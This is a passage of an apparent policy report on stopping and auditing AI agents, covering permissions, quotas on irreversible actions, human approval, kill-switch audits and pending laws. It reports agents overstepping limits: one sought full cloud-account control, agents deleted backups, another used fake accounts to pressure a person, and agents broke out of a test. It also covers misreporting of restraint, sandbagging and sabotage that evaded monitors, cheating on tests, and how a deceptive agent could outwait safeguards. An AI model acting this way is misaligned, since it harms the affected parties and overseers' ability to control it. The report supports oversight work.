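Narrow permissions are inconvenient, so people widen them. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed the agent to run any Python program, which can do almost anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Agents can also widen their own permissions. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data,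 it tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account, but the automatic monitor blocked it.

Unattended agents need a stricter default because nobody is there to approve their actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a program starts Claude Code without choosing a permission mode, recent versions block any action that needs approval unless the owner has allowed it in advance.

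A shared quota limits the total number of irreversible actions that a group of agents can take. Before each one, an agent must claim a remaining slot from a counter that it cannot tamper with. The counter must handle requests one at a time. Otherwise, two agents could both see that four of five slots are taken and both act, exceeding the limit.

The quota should also count effects, such as recipients, dollars or deleted records, instead of commands. One command can email 10,000 customers, and at PocketOS a single request deleted both the database and its backups. The case for shared quotas is based on arithmetic and an analogy with spending limits, and would be easy to test on agents in a simulated company.

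Delays, covered in an earlier section, are another limit of this kind.

### Human approval at volume

Approval has a big advantage over a kill switch because an agent waiting for approval only loses time, whereas a harmful agent continues to do harm while staff decide whether to stop it. The weakness of approval is that people stop reading the requests.

In Anthropic's experiment, described earlier, testers approved most of the dangerous commands and did worst after 50 or more requests. Asking for approval only before irreversible actions would not always keep the number of requests low. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four agent sessions at once. At the rates used above, four agents would send about 38 requests an hour and pass 50 in less than an hour and a half, and a hundred copies of an agent would send one about every four seconds.

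People do pay attention to some requests. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of its requests to run a command. They may reject many plans because they prefer another design rather than because they see a danger, so the gap doesn't prove they would catch a harmful plan. Still, reviewing one plan for a whole task seems a better use of a person's attention than reviewing 50 separate steps.

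Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic monitor. Users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so other differences may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

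Someone also has to decide which actions need approval. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes of reversibility and put 21.5 percent in the least reversible one. These ratings are drafts, and reversibility is hard to judge. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI assistant's help, about half changed, mostly to a less reversible class.

An action's class can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Opening a web page is usually harmless, but an agent that has just read private data could leak it in the address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi therefore tested a rule that asks for approval when an agent that has read data tries to contact an outside address not on an approved list. In recordings of 29 successful attacks, the rule would have asked about the harmful action every time. A simpler rule that asks about every action that changes something would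 have asked about the harmful action in 18. Each rule would have produced about 1.6 requests per harmless session. The recordings cannot show whether a person would have refused the harmful actions.

Approval requests would also be more useful if they explained how to undo the action. Kang and colleagues designed POLAR, the reversibility checker described earlier, to work out the recovery steps before the action runs, so that a person can inspect them first.

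### Whether models recognise an irreversible action

If models reliably paused before making irreversible mistakes, people would have fewer actions to approve, but tests from the first half of 2026 were discouraging. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and refuse or ask on the other, for example because two documents contradict each other. The best model got both tasks right in 59.5 percent of pairs.

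Models showed no more restraint when a task would change something than when it only called for a report. Some acted before noticing a problem, including seven that cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. In 2.6 percent of the runs that called for restraint, the agent took the action or delivered the result and then claimed to have held back.

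Newer models do better when something signals a problem. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, asked agents to carry out irreversible actions such as cancelling "the" reservation under a name that two reservations shared. What the agents did depended on what the search tool returned:

| Search result when two reservations match | 36 earlier models acted | Three newest models acted |
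|---|---|---|
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |
| One reservation, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One reservation, and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One reservation, and no hint of another | 79% | 93–100% |

The newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) checked the second reservation whenever the tool's count included it. When the tool's output didn't indicate a second reservation, they had no reason to look for one. In a simulated shop where two customers shared a name and postcode, two of the newest models changed the wrong customer's account in about a fifth of conversations if the tool returned that customer first. A tool that required the customer's street before returning any account solved the problem. The 13 earlier models that used it completed about as many tasks as they did when only one customer had that name.

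Making an action reversible did not always make agents more careful about its effects. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier models a tool that could undo the action, and those that had previously held back acted more often. Undoing an action is of little use to a customer who does not know that anything went wrong, and most of the models that acted told the user about the doubt in no more than half of those cases.

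Even reading can be irreversible, because an agent cannot undo what it has learned. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) found no earlier benchmark in which reading something changes what an agent can do later. In the agent benchmarks that Ding and colleagues examined, a payment or deletion counts as correct if it completes the task, whether or not the agent recorded a way to trace and repair it.

OpenAI's own tests show that training can make a large difference. In simulated workplaces designed to provoke mistakes, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4 percent. Instructions on when to check with the user before acting lowered the rates to 8.0 percent for Sol and 3.0 percent for Astra. Astra took no destructive actions with or without these instructions.

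Progress has not been steady, however. On an earlier test of whether models avoid overwriting a user's data, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, down from 0.88 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI had stopped relying on extra cautionary instructions for the newer model. Caution can also interrupt work. OpenAI warns developers that Astra may stop to ask a question when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and continue.

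*Revisable by Design* (2026) considers what happens when new information arrives partway through a task and makes an agent's earlier actions wrong. No improvement to the model can then reduce the work needed to repair them, but providing tools that can reverse actions and postponing irreversible steps can. This follows almost directly from the definition of an irreversible action, but it is a good reason to work on tools as well as models.

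### The case that general safeguards are enough today

Most agent actions appear easy to undo, and a person is usually involved. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of almost a million actions by customers' agents were irreversible. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where programmers keep earlier versions of their work. About 80 percent of all the actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically, but they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

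Several modest safeguards together can make harm rare. Suppose 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible, one in 1,000 of those is harmful, and an automatic check blocks 89 percent of the harmful ones. An agent would cause about one irreversible harm per million actions, or about one every five weeks at 20 actions a minute. The Hugging Face attack is partly consistent with this, because OpenAI had switched off several of its usual safeguards for the test.

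This argument is good for ordinary office and coding work by one agent or a few. It is weaker for agents in general, because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic often could not tell whether they were real or part of a test. The data also end in early 2026. A safeguard may also fail, as when agents deleted the backups at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS.

### The case that they would fail against more capable agents

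People do not react faster when agents speed up. If agents become ten times as fast and a company runs ten times as many, they take a hundred times as many actions before a person can stop them. Even if the share of harmful actions falls tenfold, they still do ten times as much harm. Only automatic safeguards and limits set in advance can keep up with that growth.

A more serious objection is that the calculations above treat harmful actions as random, but a capable agent might cause harm deliberately. Such an agent could behave well throughout the staged rollout, wait until nobody was watching, and then use its five permitted actions on the five most damaging targets. An average failure rate measured in normal use would be of almost no use in predicting this.

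Some of the abilities an agent would need to defeat several safeguards at once already exist. OpenAI reports that Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Isolation, access limits and monitoring all depend on software, so an agent with this skill could cause all three to fail. Astra also has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that the monitors missed.

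Those tests measured what Astra can do when instructed to. Without such instructions, it respected limits better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI gave agents extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the test's equipment. Sol made a substantial attack in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra made none. More capable models can therefore be safer, and the argument above depends on the possibility that training will at some point fail unnoticed. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in these tests does not prove that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

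Limits that other organisations enforce are the most likely to hold against such an agent. A bank can refuse a payment above a set amount whatever happens to the company's computers. But an agent that lacks a permission can still ask someone who has it. In the British incident, the agent used fake accounts to pressure a person into accepting its code. Limits on an agent therefore also have to cover what people may do at its request.

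## Checking an organisation's claim to be prepared

An organisation that claims to be prepared can usually produce a policy, a diagram of its safeguards and a record of a past exercise. An auditor, regulator or board member has to find out whether the safeguards would work if they were needed today. Live tests and records of real use are better evidence than plans, so reviewers should spend most of their time on them.

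### Listing what there is to stop

The review starts with the organisation's own list of its AI agents, showing what each one can reach and how many copies can run at once. The reviewer then builds a second list from invoices for AI models, active credentials and network records, without help from the team that wrote the first. An agent that appears only on the second list probably has no tested kill switch. Such a check could have helped OpenAI in July 2026, when its staff overlooked one version of the research model.

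For each safeguard, the reviewer asks for a document, watches a test and obtains a number.

| Safeguard | Document to request | Test to witness | Number to obtain | Sign of a hollow claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | The rule for widening or withdrawing a release | Release a change with a harmless planted fault to the first group | Share of last year's changes that skipped a stage | Data, settings or agents' instructions go to everyone at once |
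| Anomaly monitoring | The alert log, with the outcome of each alert | Have an agent do something odd but harmless that the monitoring team has not seen | Share of past alerts acted on | Nobody knows who read last Sunday's alerts |
| Kill switch | A list of who can stop each agent, and how | Stop the live system, or a full-size copy, without warning | Measured response time and date of the last live test | The only proof of a stop is the agent's own status page |
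| Rollback | A list of what staff can restore and who can delete the backups | Restore yesterday's data to a spare machine | Time taken and hours of work lost | The agent's credentials can delete the backups |
| Limits on irreversible actions | A list of these actions, with the cap on each | Try to exceed a cap with two copies at once | Share of irreversible actions under a cap | The limit exists only in the agent's instructions |
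| Drill | The last drill's report and the list of fixes | Run a surprise drill that the reviewer has written | Share of earlier findings fixed | Every drill has been a success |

Some of these numbers can mislead. The date of the last live test means little if the system has had a major change since. Slow cases don't show up in an average response time, so the reviewer should also ask for the slowest of the last ten. The share of irreversible actions under a cap can look high because of trivial actions. If an agent sent 9,800 capped emails last month and made 200 uncapped bank transfers, 98 percent of its irreversible actions were capped, even though only the transfers could bankrupt the company.

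A reviewer can check the alert log with a small sample. If staff ignored 20 percent of serious alerts, a random sample of 15 serious alerts would have about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁵) of including at least one they ignored. The reviewer also has to judge what staff did about each alert. If the log recorded only whether someone had opened each alert, OpenAI's handling of the 27 June alert would have counted as a success.

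The same tests apply to products that a company buys. According to Axios, the "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, can halt one request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials that agents need. MuleSoft says this works even if the agent tries to evade it. A buyer could test that claim by leaving a spare credential, which the product does not manage, where the agent can find it. The agent at PocketOS found its access key in a similar way.

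### Who may order a stop, and what it costs them

The reviewer should ask who is on duty now and what that person is allowed to stop without anyone's approval. Phoning the person, at night if possible, is worthwhile because staff often believe they have less authority than the policy gives them. If a committee has to decide, the reviewer should find out how long it took to assemble last time.

A checker can also ask whether the person loses anything by ordering a stop. Suppose an engineer gets a $4,000 bonus if the service is available 99.9 percent of the year, which allows under nine hours of downtime. One long stop that proves unnecessary could cost the engineer the whole bonus, and the engineer earns nothing for a justified one. Not counting downtime from stops ordered in good faith would remove that penalty.

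As well as checking the bonus rules, the reviewer should ask for a record of every stop in the past year, including unnecessary ones, and speak privately to the people who ordered them. If a company had hundreds of alerts and no unnecessary stops, its staff probably wait until they are certain before ordering one, though they may have excellent judgement.

The check should also cover who can approve a restart. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later. Someone not responsible for the project's deadline should have to agree to a restart.

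### A purchasing agent that passes on paper

A hypothetical restaurant chain uses eight copies of an AI agent to order printed packaging, which suppliers will not take back. Each copy normally places about five orders a day, but a faulty one could place a $400 order every two minutes. If all eight had this fault, they could spend $1,600 a minute.

The company's documents are good. They authorise the employee on duty to stop every copy within five minutes and set a cap of $20,000 a day. According to the report on a drill in the spring, the stop took four minutes.

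The reviewer sets up a dummy supplier, so that test orders cost nothing, and makes two live checks. On a Saturday evening, one copy of the agent starts placing odd orders. The employee on duty notices within a minute but believes that a manager has to approve a stop, and the manager calls back half an hour later. The status page then shows the agent as stopped, but queued orders keep reaching the dummy supplier for another ten minutes, which brings the response time to 41 minutes.

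In the second check, all eight copies place orders at once. The total passes $20,000 because each copy has its own counter, so the real cap is $160,000 a day.

| Evidence | Response time | Loss before the stop if all eight copies fail | Most they could spend in a day if nobody notices | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 5 minutes | $8,000 | $20,000 | The agent may run unattended |
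| Two live checks | 41 minutes | $65,600 | $160,000 | A person must approve every order |
| A new surprise test after repairs | 6 minutes | $9,600 | $20,000 | The agent may run unattended until the next major change |

The repairs take little work. The company tells staff in writing that they need no approval, makes the stop command empty the queue, and has all the copies share one counter. Passing one test after the repairs is still weak evidence, so the reviewer should ask for another surprise test each quarter.

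The verdicts in the table specify what the agent may do, which is more useful than a pass or a fail. The chain can keep using its agent while making the repairs, and the board knows how much money is at risk.

### What AI developers have published

The leading AI developers have published long safety frameworks, which mainly describe the dangerous abilities a model might have and the precautions each one requires. A reviewer who applied the procedure to these frameworks would learn a lot about the models but little about how quickly staff could stop one.

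| Developer | What it has stated | What tests or real events have shown | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its 2024 policy promised exercises for a stolen model or a pause in training | It published error rates for Claude Code's monitor, and it withdrew two models from all customers in June 2026 | How the exercises went, and how fast staff could stop copies used inside the company |
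| Google DeepMind | Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covers models that might interfere with their own shutdown | It publishes tests of what its models can do | Whether staff have rehearsed a shutdown, and how long it took |
| OpenAI | Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has an internal group review safeguards, and its rules of August 2026 set time limits for responding to alerts | In July 2026, staff took more than five hours after an alert to begin stopping a test | Whether staff now meet the time limits, and how many alerts are false |
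| xAI | Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 promises a temporary shutdown if running a system would make a catastrophe materially more likely | It publishes tests of how its models behave | Who would decide, on what evidence, and how fast |

Most of the developers' statements are written plans. The strongest evidence in the table comes from two events that no company staged as a demonstration. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models showed that it can cut off customers completely, but not that it can stop its own internal agents. OpenAI's slow shutdown reflects poorly on the safeguards it had last July, but outsiders know more about its response time than about any other developer's.

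None of this shows that the developers are unprepared, since a company may rehearse often and publish nothing. But the missing information matters most when it concerns who can order the stop, and the public documents that Carlucci and colleagues studied named nobody with that authority. OpenAI's August rules partly fill that gap.

Regulators will see more than the public. Under California's main AI safety law, developers must send the state reports of serious incidents and assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. The California Legislature exempted both from the state's public records law. Some secrecy is justified, because an incident report may describe a security flaw that still exists. But developers could now publish the date of their last shutdown drill and how long it took, which would help an attacker much less.

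The federal government has been no more open. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI's abilities but decided not to release it.

Outside auditors could partly check an organisation's claim to be prepared if they were independent. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of METR, one of the organisations that investigated OpenAI's agents. Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. If a company can choose not to invite auditors back, they have a reason to avoid tests that could embarrass it. A board can reduce this pressure by hiring the auditor directly for a fixed term and letting the auditor choose when to test.

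### What the law requires

A law can require a capability (such as being able to stop a system), a plan, a test or a report. Tests are the most useful of these for judging preparedness, but lawmakers have so far mostly required plans and reports.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Capability to stop | Plan | Test | Incident report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Bill in a House committee | Yes | Not directly | None in advance; an audit after a shutdown order | Within 15 days |
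| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | No | Yes, published | Developers describe their own | Within 15 days |
| Executive order of 18 September (California) | In force, but binds only state agencies | No | No | No | No |
| November recommendations (California) | Proposals | Yes | Yes | Yes, including a demonstrated shutdown | Within 48 hours |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | No | Yes, published | Developers describe their own | Within 72 hours |
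| EU AI Act, most capable general models | In force | No | Yes, under the code of practice | Yes, of the model | Yes; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Passed, but the start date has been in dispute | Yes | Yes | Yes, before sale | Yes |

Under California's SB 53, the main duties of the largest frontier developers are to publish a safety framework, report certain critical incidents and protect whistleblowers (Governor of California, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while giving the government the power to check. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step and says New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

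SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face may not have qualified. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but this part excludes some behaviour during tests.

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California responded to this and other gaps with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order asked officials to study four changes: placing independent reviewers inside AI companies, having reviewers verify the companies' safety documents, requiring a kill switch that a reviewer checks continually, and widening the definition of critical incidents to include more losses of control. The order itself put no duty on developers. It also set deadlines for two new laws on auditors, with application rules for independent reviewers due by May 2027.

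California had considered a mandatory kill switch before. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers, before they began training a large model, to be able to carry out a full shutdown. Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and has now revived part of it.

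The officials' recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and use, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut those systems down. A reviewer would learn more from that demonstration than from published plans, provided it is unannounced and covers internal copies. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the experts also want the state to license auditors and to consider assigning them to companies, which would remove much of the pressure that Saurous described. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reports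 and shutdown powers.

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

The EU's rules for general models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, require developers to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code's deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

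A separate part of the EU law covers AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring and medical devices. It requires that a person be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, and that the system then halt in a safe state. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases to December 2027 or later.

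Reports help regulators learn from an incident but come too late to stop it. At the rate Hugging Face recorded on 11 July, OpenAI's agents would take about 15,000 actions in 48 hours and 115,000 in 15 days.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced this bill in the US House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its link to the Hugging Face attack. It covers companies that earned at least $500 million in a year from an AI system they offer to others, if the computing used to develop that system cost more than $100 million.

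The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require these companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a covered incident has occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, concealment from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage.

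The company must then preserve the model and its records, tell users where feasible, and confirm that it has complied. Officials check compliance by audit or inspection. Ignoring an order could cost $20 million a day. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 4 percent of a year's income from the system.

The bill does not require anyone to test the kill switch before an emergency. The department might add a test when it writes the detailed rules, but as written, the bill puts the first audit after the first order. The Salem nuclear plant also had a shutdown system that looked adequate until the plant needed it. Requiring an unannounced test each year, with an outside witness, would fix this.

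It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems offered to third parties. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and most ran on an unreleased model. Officials could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment stopped being controlled when the agents left it. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could contest an order on this point. Congress could settle the matter by extending the bill to any incident that affects people or systems outside the test.

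In late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who will join the Democratic leadership in January, wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reports. That version might block California's proposed shutdown demonstration. According to a summary published by one of the bill's sponsors on 19 November, a revised version would override weaker state laws but keep stricter ones. Broadband Breakfast reported that the text of the revision had not yet appeared.

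### Objections to government shutdown powers

One objection is that officials could misuse the power or use it on weak evidence. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models was, in effect, a shutdown by the government. Anthropic said the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues, in an article summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), that the episode showed the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it.

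The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act draw the opposite lesson from the same event. They call the use of export law awkward and argue that a dedicated law would provide clear authority and a clear process (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill does improve on June's procedure by listing the incidents that justify an order, requiring a proportionate response and a report to Congress, and allowing an appeal to a federal court.

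The protection is still weak. The bill sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's decision and no expiry date for an order. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. If orders lapsed after a few days unless a judge renewed them, the Secretary could still act quickly, and a mistaken order would do less harm. California's experts would narrow the power differently, by having the state step in when a company refuses to contain its own system.

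Critics also worry that businesses that depend on a model would lose service, a problem raised in TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). The sponsors answer that the response would be graduated, starting with a slowdown. Under the bill, the department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier model. It would not have to act on either factor, so a hospital should not count on keeping service.

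A third group of critics thinks the switch itself would be dangerous. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that mandatory kill switches would threaten critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read protected messages, and a researcher soon found a flaw in it. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) takes a similar view.

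The comparison is only partly fair. The Clipper Chip gave the government its own means of access, while this bill instead has officials order a company to act. And developers can already cut off the models they host, as Anthropic did in June. But a company that prepares to obey such orders quickly will create a procedure that an attacker could trigger with a forged order. A reviewer should therefore send the company both a real order and a fake one to check that staff can tell them apart.

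Supporters reply that control makes wider use possible. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," says Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill. The analogy works only if the brakes have been tested. It also doesn't cover copies of a model that other people have downloaded and run on their own machines, because an order to the developer cannot stop them. Neither side discusses this limit much.
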